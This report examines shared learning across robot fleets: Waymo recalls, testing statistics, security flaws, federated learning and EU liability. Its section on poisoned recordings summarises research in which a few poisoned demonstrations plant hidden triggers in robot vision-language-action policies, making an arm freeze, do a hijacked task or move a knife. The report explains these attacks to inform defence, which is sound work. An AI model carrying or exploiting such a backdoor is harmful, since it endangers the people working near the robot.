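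Despite the update, eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more did so on 9 November, after Waymo had added new restrictions, according to the company filing reported in Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, a figure also given in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). On 20 November it was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

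An operator can restrict what its robots do much faster than it can correct a policy. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a road. By the end of that day, the company had tightened the weather limits and changed the maps for all 3,791 affected cars, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. A letter from NHTSA lists these changes as an interim remedy and says the permanent one is still under development. Within minutes of finding the cracks, a warehouse could likewise tell every arm to leave glass bottles to people. The restriction reaches every robot through the same connection that spreads the fault, but the November incidents show that the first restriction may be too loose.

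### Limits that the policy can't change

Staged rollout and rollback depend on somebody noticing a fault. Independent limits on speed and force can reduce the harm before anyone notices. If a faulty policy tries to move a hand at 2 metres per second and a separate program limits it to 0.5, the hand hits with a sixteenth of the energy it would otherwise have. A limit on pushing force would also have interrupted the bottle fault as it developed, because the arms could not have recorded pushes above the limit for the policy to copy.

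Such limits can't stop a robot from making a mistake while staying within them. An arm can put medicine in the wrong customer's box without exceeding a speed or force limit. Similarly, Waymo's report on the school-bus fault states that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions kept working fully while the cars passed the buses. That reduced the danger but didn't stop the cars from wrongly passing.

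If every robot runs the same limiting program, an error in that program can affect all of them. Engineers can lower the risk by keeping the program short, changing it rarely and never releasing it together with a new policy. Some limits need no software. For example, a motor too weak to push with more than 20 newtons will stay within that limit after any update.

### How many hours of testing it takes

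Before relying on an update, an operator might want to show that serious failures happen less than once in 10,000 hours. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours would be e^(−T/10,000). That chance falls to 5% when

T = 10,000 × ln 20 ≈ 30,000 hours.

After about 30,000 hours of operation without a failure, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is lower than one per 10,000 hours. A fleet reaches that total sooner if more of its robots do the same job with the same policy.

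| Robots under test, each working 20 hours a day | Hours per day | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 robots in one role | 20,000 | 1.5 |
| 50 robots in each of 20 roles | 1,000 | 30 |
| A trial with 10 robots | 200 | 150 |

A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 47,000 hours, which is 47 days for each of the 20 roles. Even at one failure in 10,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 robots would have two failures a day. If each failure could injure somebody, the operator might aim for one failure in a million hours. Demonstrating that rate would take the whole fleet 150 days of work without a failure, or more than eight years in each role.

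Strictly, the evidence also applies only to the version tested. If each role gets a new policy every week, its 50 robots accumulate 7,000 hours between updates, which is only enough to show a failure rate below about one in 2,300 hours. A fleet that learns continuously and sends out a new version every few minutes has almost no such evidence for any one version. Engineers may be able to argue that a small change leaves most behaviour unchanged, but Waymo's change to its predictions shows how that argument can fail.

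Adding robots to a test does little to show how they handle events that hit them all at once. If a site has one power cut a year on average, a test that lasts 1.5 days has a 0.4% chance of including one, however many robots take part. The ten-robot trial has a 34% chance because it lasts 150 days. Instead of waiting for such events, operators can cut the power or the network connection on purpose during a test, and see what the robots do and how many calls for help arrive.

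### Whether different models protect a fleet

Giving each role its own policy can limit how many robots a fault reaches. Suppose each new policy has a 1% chance of a serious fault that testing misses and that stops every robot using the policy. If all 1,000 robots share one policy, an update has a 1% chance of stopping them all. If the fleet has 20 roles with separate policies and independent faults, a round of updates has an 18% chance of stopping at least one role, but almost no chance of stopping all 20. The average number of robots stopped is ten in both cases.

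Which fleet works better depends on how the roles fit together. If each role packs a different product, losing one role cuts output by 5%, which a company can probably tolerate. But if every order passes through all 20 roles, losing any of them stops the whole warehouse once the stock between stages runs out. The specialised fleet would then stop about 18 times as often as the fleet with one policy.

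Specialisation also leaves fewer substitutes when the robots in one role stop working. Because the robots in each role collect evidence 20 times as slowly as the whole fleet would, testing is more likely to miss rare faults. The 1% chance assumed for both fleets might therefore be too low for the specialists.

Separate policies for different roles may also share a fault. If they share a backbone that accounts for half of the 1% risk, a round of updates that includes a new backbone has a 0.5% chance of stopping all 1,000 robots, and an almost 10% chance of including at least one faulty task module. Even policies with no parameters in common can share a fault if their developers trained them on the same mislabelled recordings, or never considered a power cut.

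Waymo's November 2026 recalls covered both the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system, according to Tiền Phong, as did its flooding recall, according to Fox Business. The two generations presumably share much of their software, so the recalls are only weak evidence that truly different systems would fail together. But an operator can't assume that machines with different version numbers will fail independently.

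For robots with the same body, it is therefore hard to justify training separate policies just to protect against shared faults. A cheaper option is to leave a few robots in every role on the previous version for some weeks. If an update stops 45 of the 50 packers, the other five can handle urgent orders while engineers roll back the update. This doesn't help if both versions contain the fault. For such faults, it is most useful to separate the policy from the program that limits or stops the robot. The two should share as little code, data and network equipment as possible, because the program has to work when the policy doesn't.

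## Corrupted data, intrusion and privacy in shared learning

A careless labeller caused the cracked bottles, but an attacker could have caused them deliberately. An outsider or a malicious contributor can corrupt the recordings that robots send in, tamper with the shared model, or take over the channel that carries updates to the robots. Accidental faults tend to appear in ordinary work, so a staged rollout can catch them, but an attacker can design a fault that stays hidden until a chosen moment.

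### Poisoned recordings

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. It can give a policy a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only with a trigger, such as a certain word in the instruction or a certain object on the table.

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested this on a real robot arm that had to place a Lego brick on a black square. They trained three versions of a small open-source VLA on 320 ordinary recordings, adding one poisoned recording for the second version and three for the third. The poisoned recordings paired a trigger word with a fixed arm position unrelated to the task. Each version made 30 attempts without the trigger word and 90 with it.

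| Poisoned recordings | Success without the trigger | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

The unfamiliar word made even the clean policy perform worse, so poisoning accounts only for the fall from 27.8% to zero, not the whole fall from 50%. With three poisoned recordings, the arm went to the fixed position and stayed there. With one, it still moved towards the brick but rarely finished the task, which an operator might blame on a loose camera. Without the trigger, all three versions of the policy performed about equally well, so ordinary testing would not have found the backdoor.

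The experiment covered one job, one model and one type of arm. Bühler and Schutera calculate that poisoning 1% of a collection of 22,900 volunteers' recordings would take about 230 bad ones, but they didn't test this. They also cite research in which about 250 poisoned samples were enough to poison language models of very different sizes. If robot policies behave the same way, adding more clean recordings won't weaken the attack much.

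Making a robot do a different job is harder than making it stop. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the training recordings for four VLAs in simulation. The trigger was an object in the robot's view, meant to make the robot do a job the attacker chose, such as moving a cup when the instruction named a bowl. The attack worked in 78.2% of attempts on average, while success at ordinary jobs was about four percentage points below published scores for unpoisoned policies. The researchers also hijacked a real robot.

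But this attacker controls the training process as well as the recordings. Two earlier methods, which mixed the same share of poisoned recordings into a more ordinary training process, succeeded only 13% and 15% of the time. A supplier who trains a fleet's model could therefore do more precise harm than a contributor who only sends in recordings.

One of those weaker methods can still produce alarming behaviour. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, includes a demonstration with a real robot arm. When told to put a carrot in a pot, the arm did so correctly. When an aubergine was on the table as the trigger, the same instruction made the arm pick up a knife and move it to the middle of the workspace. A limit on speed or force would not have prevented this.

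### Backdoors in the shared model

Most operators start from a VLA that somebody else has trained, and further training on their own clean recordings may not remove a backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes a backdoor in the parts of a VLA that further training changes least. It largely survived clean training, and the researchers tested it on a real arm as well as in simulation. Freezing the backbone, as Wang and colleagues did, would also preserve any backdoor in it.

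An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't easily test for it. Trying 10,000 objects for two minutes each would keep one robot arm busy for about two weeks, and the trigger might be a word instead. Some researchers therefore look for signs of a trigger while the robot works. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that looks for a small part of the camera image that attracts an unusual amount of the policy's attention. If hiding that part returns the policy's internal signals to their normal range, that part is probably a trigger. The method made attacks less successful without retraining the policy or disrupting its ordinary work. It is designed for visual triggers, so it doesn't protect against trigger words.

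### Flaws that could spread between robots

An attacker who can take over the robots doesn't need to poison their data. In September 2025, two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, disclosed a flaw in four robot models from the Chinese maker Unitree, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The robots received their Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth and relied on secret keys that were built into their software and had become public. Anyone within Bluetooth range could use the keys to take full control. The researchers warned that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help.

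The four models were two humanoids and two four-legged robots. MITRE's *CVE-2025-35027*, the official record of the flaw, explains that they share firmware, the basic software built into a machine. Their different bodies therefore did not protect them from the flaw.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May, and they say the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

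In August 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed new ways to take over a version of Unitree's G1 humanoid. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that he tested whether an attack could spread between robots, but only with two in one room. The attack relied partly on a Unitree cloud service that gave users the key to a robot without checking that they owned it. Unitree fixed this in July, before Laflamme published. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), he says new firmware released on 1 September blocks the attack, though he hasn't verified this, and he praised the company's quick response.

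A central service can also let an attacker use one robot to reach others far away. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a researcher who found that credentials from one Shark robot vacuum could be used to send commands to others in the same region of a cloud service. He tested this only on two vacuums he had bought. On models with the right hardware, he could see the live camera feed, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. The maker, SharkNinja, fixed the problem on its servers in July 2026, so owners didn't have to do anything.

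Fixes that owners have to install take longer to reach every machine. When Universal Robots, which makes factory arms, issued a patch for a critical flaw in 2026, each arm stayed exposed until someone updated it, according to TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*. An attacker needed access to the factory's network, and US authorities knew of no attacks that had used the flaw. Many robots may never get a fix. In a new public database of robot security flaws, only 127 of 255 robot-specific entries had confirmed evidence of a fix, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

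### Signatures, records and separate controls

A robot needs a way to check that an update comes from its maker or operator, and encryption alone doesn't provide one. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, explains that Unitree encrypted its firmware updates but left the key material where attackers could find it, so they could alter an update and the robot would still trust it. As of February 2026, the problem appeared to affect all the company's current models, but nobody had published a way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge.

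With a digital signature, the operator calculates a short fingerprint of the update and signs the fingerprint with a private key that never leaves the operator's premises. Each robot holds only the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one, so an attacker who takes a robot apart can't use its key to sign a false update. Changing a single parameter of a signed update changes the fingerprint, so the robot rejects the update.

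A signature proves who released a policy, but not that the policy is safe. If poisoned recordings reach the training computers, the operator will sign the policy trained on them and every robot will accept it. An old version with a known flaw also still has a valid signature, so robots should refuse old versions unless the operator signs a separate permission to roll back.

The NSA, a US intelligence agency that also advises on computer security, recommends using digital signatures and keeping records of where training data came from. For each recording, a fleet's records would list the robot that made it, the date, the policy version and the person who labelled it. If the operator learns that an attacker has controlled robot 14 since 3 March, it can remove that robot's recordings from that date onward and retrain from an earlier version of the policy. Robots can also sign their recordings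 to stop outsiders from adding false ones, but a hijacked robot could sign false recordings with its own key.

The risk of attack is another reason to separate the policy from the program that limits speed and force. An attacker with full control of a robot's main computer can switch off any safety program that runs on it. Engineers can instead put the limits on a separate controller that doesn't accept updates over the fleet's network, and wire the emergency stop to cut power directly. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in other countries warn that adding AI to industrial systems can lead to safety processes being bypassed.

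### What recordings reveal

Even if nobody attacks a fleet, pooling its recordings can expose the people around the robots. A home robot's cameras might record visitors, the medicines on a table and the hours when the house is empty. A hospital robot might record a patient getting out of bed, or a name and diagnosis on a screen. In a warehouse, the recordings could show how fast each person works and when they rest, as well as the company's confidential procedures. A robot's owner can agree to share the recordings, but visitors, patients and employees may have little real choice. Blurring faces helps only partly, since a manager can identify the only person on the night shift without seeing her face.

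The home-robot maker 1X relies on this kind of data to train NEO, a $20,000 humanoid. The first buyers must agree to let employees look through the robot's cameras and control it remotely, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. Owners can choose when this happens, and 1X promises to blur the faces of people who don't want to appear. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says, "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product."

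BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that owners can opt out of "certain data collection and sharing practices". Both accounts can be true if the opt-out covers only some uses of the video. A buyer would need to know which uses it covers, and whether the robot blurs faces before the video leaves the house or the company blurs them afterwards.

TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports a survey of the outlet's WhatsApp followers about the arrangement. Of those who responded, 409 were unsure about the data but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, 340 called it a total breach of privacy, and only 48 were happy for the robot to train in their home. These were volunteers from one outlet's audience, so they may not represent buyers.

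### Learning without collecting the recordings

Federated learning is an alternative that keeps recordings where the robots made them. A server sends each home, hospital or company a copy of the policy. Each site trains its copy on its own recordings and sends back only the changes to the parameters. The server combines these changes into a new policy, and the cycle repeats.

Researchers have begun to apply this to VLAs. In *FedVLA* (2025), robots send the server only their changes to a shared middle section of the network, and the server combines these selectively because the robots do different tasks. *ForgeVLA* (2026) deals with recordings that lack the written instructions a VLA needs for training. Software at each site chooses the most likely instruction from a fixed list, so the site doesn't have to send its images away for labelling. *ForgeVLA* performed significantly better than other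 federated methods on several benchmarks. That comparison doesn't show how much skill a fleet would gain or lose by pooling its recordings instead.

*RoboFL* (2026), which tested federated learning in simulation and on real robots, acknowledges that parameter changes may still leak information. For example, suppose one unit of a network multiplies the brightness of two pixels, x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, by two weights and adds a constant called a bias. A training step on one image changes each weight in proportion to the unit's error times the pixel's brightness, and the bias in proportion to the error alone. If the bias changes by 0.5, the weights change by 0.4 and 0.15. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives the original pixel values, 0.8 and 0.3.

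A real update combines many images and training steps, which makes the images much harder to recover, but not necessarily impossible. An update can also reveal private information even if no images are recovered. For example, a home that sends changes to a module for helping people into wheelchairs probably has a wheelchair user.

Masking can hide individual updates from the server. Suppose two robots have changes of 1.0 and 1.1 to send, and they secretly agree on the random number 7. One adds it and sends 8.0, while the other subtracts it and sends −5.9. The server can't work out either robot's change from these numbers, but they add up to 2.1, the correct total. Because the server can't see individual changes, it also can't detect an absurd one.

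### When a specialist looks like an attacker

If the server can see the contributions, it can protect the policy by replacing the average with a statistic that extreme values hardly affect. Suppose five arms propose these changes to one parameter:

1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 5.0.

The mean is 1.8, nearly twice what most of the arms proposed. The median, the middle value when the proposals are sorted, is 1.0. If an attacker sent the 5.0 and raised it to 500, the mean would jump to 100.8 and the median would stay the same. For a whole policy, the server can take the median of each parameter separately. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) includes a proof that no combining rule can guarantee this kind of protection unless honest contributors outnumber the attackers.

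But the 5.0 might come from a robot that is working properly. If four arms pack boxes and the fifth packs wine glasses, the fifth may need a larger change. The median excludes that change just as it would exclude an attacker's, and the shared policy never learns to pack glasses.

Other defences besides the median share this weakness. *RobustFSM* (2025) notes that a common way to filter out attackers is to keep only contributors that closely resemble one another. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) explains that the limit on a robust average's error depends on how much the honest contributions vary. If the honest contributions are all identical and in the majority, the result is exactly right. The guarantee weakens as the robots become more specialised.

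The protection can do harm even when there is no attacker. *FedRAD* (2021) reports experiments in which all contributors were honest but had very different data. Two robust methods blocked some contributors and learned more slowly, while ordinary averaging still performed well.

When a model has several parameters, taking the median of each one can discard everything that specialists learn. Suppose three robots propose changes of (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), because each robot's job depends on a different parameter. The mean is (1, 1, 1), which keeps a third of each change. The median is (0, 0, 0), so the fleet learns nothing. Real specialists can come close to this pattern, since most parameters in the MergeVLA experiments mattered to only one specialist.

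### Comparing robots within a role

The server can avoid mistaking specialists for attackers by comparing each robot only with others in the same role. If five glass-packing arms propose 4.8, 5.0, 5.1, 4.9 and 5.0, the median is 5.0 and the fleet keeps what they have learned. An attacker who controls one of them can hardly change the median. This comparison works best for task modules, which belong to one role. Changes to a shared backbone come from every role, so legitimate changes may still conflict.

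Smaller groups are easier to take over, however. A median across 100 robots withstands up to 49 bad ones, but in a role with five robots it withstands only two, and in a role with three, only one. With two robots the median is the same as the mean, so one bad robot can shift the result by any amount, and a robot alone in its role has no others to be compared with.

If an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over each robot, independently of the others, the chance of losing the majority in a role with five robots is about 0.9%. A fleet with 20 such roles has a 16% chance of losing the majority in at least one of them, while the chance of losing half of all 100 robots is practically zero. If a flaw lets an infection spread by Bluetooth, the robots' chances aren't independent, because robots in the same role often work in the same room. Once most of the robots in a role are infected, the attackers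 control the median.

Roles with few robots are also harder to keep private. Operators can add random noise to a combined update so that nobody can tell what any one robot contributed. The amount needed depends on how far one robot can shift the average. If each contribution must lie between −1 and 1, one robot can shift the average of 100 robots by at most 0.02, but the average of five by up to 0.4. The noise therefore has to be about 20 times as strong in the smaller group, and it may drown out what the robots learned.

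*Giskard* (2026) describes a way to compute a median while individual contributions stay hidden, using encryption techniques that let several computers calculate a result together. The method can also add noise to the result. The researchers tested how well the median resists attacks when 25 of 100 contributors are hostile. Another combining rule was more robust when the contributors' data differed most. Contributions can therefore be compared while they stay hidden, but the median works best when honest robots do similar work.

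When only one or two robots fill a role, the operator can test each new module on a fixed set of jobs before accepting it, though this won't reveal a backdoor with an unknown trigger. A person could also review the recordings, which is practical because so few robots produce them. In a home or hospital, an outsider would then see the images that federated learning was meant to keep private, unless the household or hospital reviews them itself.

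## Who certifies, answers for and owns what a fleet learns

Suppose a robot arm in a medicine warehouse learns to free jammed boxes with a quick sideways push. The arm's maker trains the push into its shared policy and sends the new version to every customer. At a furniture factory, an arm of the same model passes parts to a worker at a bench. One part catches on the edge of a tray, and the arm gives it the same push, breaking the worker's wrist.

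Besides the warehouse, four businesses were involved: the arm's maker, the supplier of the VLA that the policy started from, the integrator that installed the arm, and the factory that operates it. Suppose also that this happens in the EU in June 2027, four months after the integrator finished the installation. The dates matter because new EU rules on machines and liability take effect in stages between December 2026 and August 2028. None of these rules was written with fleet learning in mind, so applying them to the push takes some inference.

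### What the safety approval covered

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires a machine to carry a CE mark before it goes on sale or into use. For most machines, the manufacturer assesses the risks and declares that the machine meets the safety requirements, without an outside inspector.

A robot arm on its own usually counts as "partly completed machinery", because it can't do any particular job until it has a gripper, a workplace and a task. The integrator that supplies these becomes the manufacturer of the complete installation. A factory that builds its own installation takes on the manufacturer's duties.

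The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, is divided the same way. Its first part treats the robot as an incomplete machine, according to ANSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), and its second covers applications and robot cells, according to the Estonian standards body EVS (2025). So the integrator's declaration in February covered the arm, the bench and the job of passing parts. Nobody declared the policy safe for every job, and the warehouse installation's approval doesn't carry over to the factory.

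Manufacturers can choose whether to follow a standard, but if the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, reports that the EU cited the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 on 7 September 2026. That citation was under the old Machinery Directive, which the Regulation replaces in January, so manufacturers will probably need a new citation to get the same presumption under the Regulation.

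The previous edition required safety controls to reach "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The new edition largely replaces this blanket rule with requirements for individual safety functions. These requirements apply to the controls that slow or stop the arm, and nobody has to show that a learned policy makes dangerous movements that rarely.

An outside body must assess a system with "self-evolving behaviour" if it uses machine learning to perform a safety function, such as a camera system that learns to recognise people and stop the arm. The arm's policy moves furniture parts, which is not a safety function. If a separate, fixed program limits speed and force, the installation can avoid outside assessment, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to keep the policy and the safety program separate.

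Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the Regulation has no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour". This matters for fleets because the software on each robot stays fixed between updates, while the learning happens on the maker's computers. A manufacturer could argue that such a robot doesn't evolve, and a regulator could reply that the robot, the servers and the updates form one system that does. The regulator's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since the danger to the worker is the same wherever the learning happens, but the Regulation doesn't settle the question.

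Under the Regulation, manufacturers also assess danger one machine at a time. If a picker and a packer work together as a single system, the manufacturer has to consider how their interactions might endanger people. But the arms in the warehouse and the factory share only a policy, so this rule probably doesn't require anyone to assess what happens if one fault reaches both.

### Whether the update needed a new assessment

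In the European Union's definition, a physical or digital change after sale is a "substantial modification" only if it meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes certain protective measures necessary. These are either guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

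A business that makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the affected machine again.

The update clearly increased a risk. But if the factory could have made the arm safe by lowering an existing speed limit, the update would not meet the third condition, so it would not be a substantial modification, even though the arm broke somebody's wrist. The update probably would count if the arm needed a new light curtain, which stops it when a hand crosses a beam, and the integrator had to connect the curtain to the safety controls.

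The first condition raises the question of whose plan counts. The arm's maker planned the update, but the integrator is the manufacturer of the installation, and it may have known that updates would come without knowing what the arm would learn from them. A sensible reading is that a plan has to describe what may change and within what limits. Otherwise, a manufacturer could exempt every future update just by announcing that updates would come. A manufacturer that plans changes must also cover their foreseeable hazards in the original risk assessment.

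Other rules apply even to updates that fall outside the definition. For example, the controls of a self-evolving machine must not let it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". If the factory's arm counts as self-evolving, the maker would need to check each new skill against the task of every installation that receives it. A skill sent to a fleet with 20 roles would need at least 20 checks.

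A new role can cause a similar problem without any software update. If a factory reassigns an arm from stacking parts to handing them to people, the new role may fall outside the arm's intended use, because the integrator assessed the risks of stacking.

The Regulation requires a machine to collect evidence of changes to its software, and requires its manufacturer to enable a five-year log of safety-software versions. It doesn't clearly require a similar log of policy versions. After an accident, the factory might know which speed limiter was running but not which policy produced the push, unless the maker or the factory had chosen to record it.

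### The AI Act and the gap until 2028

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, deals with continued learning more directly. As adopted in 2024, it requires a new assessment when somebody substantially modifies a high-risk system. Changes that come from the system's continued learning are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The Act also requires developers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs will distort its later learning. A similar feedback loop occurred when the cracked bottles led to harder and harder pushes.

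Those rules will not apply directly to machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few articles apply. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the change is meant to spare manufacturers two separate assessments, and that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. The German occupational-safety body KAN says in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that legislators presented the change at short notice and that it long remained contentious.

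The Commission's additions must reflect the AI Act's core requirements, including those on monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents. The list of these requirements doesn't include the article with the exception for changes documented in advance. Until the Commission acts, a manufacturer that wants its robots to keep learning can rely only on the words "foreseen or planned" in the Machinery Regulation.

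It is also unclear whether the arm's policy would count as a safety component under the AI Act. The 2026 amendment defines the term to include any component meant to reduce risks and any whose failure endangers people or property. But according to its introductory text, a system intended solely for automation doesn't perform a safety function. The policy is meant to automate work, but its failure injured someone, so lawyers could argue either way.

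The accident in June 2027 would fall in the 18 months between the start of the Machinery Regulation and the deadline for its AI requirements. The general safety requirements would apply in full.

### Recalls in the United States

US car makers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA doesn't approve new software before they release it. Waymo's software release with the school-bus fault therefore needed no federal approval, and the remedy in the later recall was another update. The test under this system is whether the vehicle has a safety defect, so nobody has to decide whether an update was substantial.

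The American approach works best when somebody outside the company notices the fault, which is less likely in a factory than on a public road. The EU asks manufacturers to consider changes in advance, which suits factories better, but it defines a substantial modification so narrowly that many updates avoid a new assessment. In practice, both systems rely heavily on the company's own tests. When few robots fill a role, they can take weeks to accumulate enough hours for a serious test, so a regulator that demanded such evidence for every version would end frequent updates.

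### Robots that fall over without power

If the factory replaced its arm with a humanoid, a push that is harmless to an arm bolted to the floor could tip the humanoid over, and the factory might then need extra measures to keep it stable. Such measures can make a change a substantial modification, so the same unplanned update could require a new assessment for the humanoid but not for the arm.

BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, and that no ISO safety standard covers industrial robots that balance actively. Cutting the power usually makes a fixed arm safe, but it can make a humanoid collapse onto somebody. The Machinery Regulation allows an operational stop with the power on if the controls monitor the machine and keep it stopped, and it requires that an emergency stop not create additional risks. Engineers still need an agreed way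 to show that a walking robot meets these requirements.

A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to provide one. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, an early version that experts were reviewing. It covers legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced, in workplaces that are closed to the public or restrict its access. It doesn't cover home robots, or robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. A second part will cover installing the robots for particular jobs.

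Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the US trade association A3, expects ISO's safety standard for humanoid robots to be published around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). More than 120 experts from 17 countries are involved. Until they finish, makers of humanoids have to build their safety case from general requirements and standards for other machines.

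China is developing a broader set of rules. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) describes a framework covering training data and model deployment. A later draft calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including rules for grading robots' capabilities and giving each robot a unique identifier, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In December 2026 the industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard that would define the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers and operators, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a rule on whether a robot needs reassessment after learning a skill.

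### Who pays for the injury

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), an injured person can claim compensation by showing that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, without proving that anybody was careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and it covers only products that go on the market or into use after that date. The 1985 directive therefore still applies to most robots at work in December 2026, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it treats software as a product.

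The new Directive treats software as a product. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market, but not if the defect came from software or an update under its control. The Directive doesn't mention fleets, but an update that a maker trains and sends to its own robots fits this exception well, so the arm's maker is the most obvious target for a claim.

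The VLA supplier could also be liable, as the manufacturer of a component, if a flaw in its model made the arm defective. The supplier could defend itself by showing that the flaw came from the arm's design or the arm maker's instructions. If the maker had used a free, open-source model developed outside any commercial activity, the model's developers would be exempt and the maker would be liable for the defect.

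The integrator is the manufacturer of the installation. Under the Directive, a manufacturer's control includes third-party updates that it authorises or consents to, so an integrator that agreed to automatic updates may be liable for harm caused by what the arm learns from them. It would also have to explain why the installation's speed and force limits allowed the arm to break a wrist.

The factory is not liable under the Directive merely for using the arm. It could become liable if it had substantially modified the arm outside the maker's control and put it back into service. As an employer, it also has duties under national law, which it may have breached if it ignored an instruction to keep people away from the arm. The warehouse is probably not liable under the Directive, because it supplied recordings, and the Directive doesn't treat information as a product. That is also an inference,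 since the Directive has no rule about people who contribute training data.

If several businesses are liable, the worker can claim the full amount from any of them. The businesses then divide the cost, partly according to their contracts.

Thousands of recordings shaped the policy, so it may be impossible to say which ones made the arm push. The worker doesn't need to identify them. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the case too hard to prove, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when the worker shows that this is likely. An expert could also run the old and new policies on the same tray and compare what the arm does.

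Courts judge a product by its reasonably foreseeable uses, and a maker that sends one policy to both warehouses and factories can hardly claim that it didn't foresee the factory. The maker would therefore struggle to defend the push by arguing that it was sensible for the job where the arm learned it. This liability gives makers a reason to restrict some skills to certain roles, even if a single shared policy would perform better.

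An older robot could also come under the new Directive if a software update or continuous learning substantially modifies it, because the Directive's introductory text treats such a product as newly on the market. A robot arm sold in 2025 and updated in 2027 might therefore be covered, but only if the update met the narrow definition of a substantial modification.

### Who owns what the robots learn

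The push began as recordings of the warehouse's arm and became a change to the parameters of the maker's policy. The warehouse and the maker can have different rights over the recordings and over the parameter change.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of a connected product access to the data it generates. The warehouse could therefore ask for its arm's raw data, but couldn't use them to develop a competing robot. The maker needs a contract with the user to use any of the data that aren't personal. The Act generally excludes information that a company derives from the data through further investment. A trained policy is probably such information, so the maker could keep it, but the Act doesn't deal specifically with robot policies.

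Contracts decide most of the rest. 1X, for example, requires its first customers to let its employees look through their robots' cameras. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a startup called Shift that offered New York households free cleaning in exchange for recordings. The cleaners wore cameras in their caps, and Shift planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies.

A contract between businesses also has to settle who can use what the robots learn. A warehouse may have spent years working out how to pack fragile medicines, and a rival may use the same model of robot arm. If the contract lets the arm's maker train one policy for all its customers, the rival could receive the warehouse's method in the next update. The warehouse could insist that its recordings be used only to train a task module for its own arms. That would keep its method private, but the warehouse would have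 little claim to what other customers' robots learned.

The contract also needs to cover what happens when the warehouse changes supplier. The maker can easily delete the recordings and any private module. But anything a shared backbone learned from the recordings stays in its parameters, and the only sure way to remove it is to retrain the backbone without those recordings.

### Whether more robots lead to better data and more sales

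Makers want the right to learn from their customers' robots partly because of an argument known as the data flywheel. Robots produce data while they work, makers use the data to improve the robots, and better robots sell in larger numbers and produce more data. The company with the best robots would then keep extending its lead.

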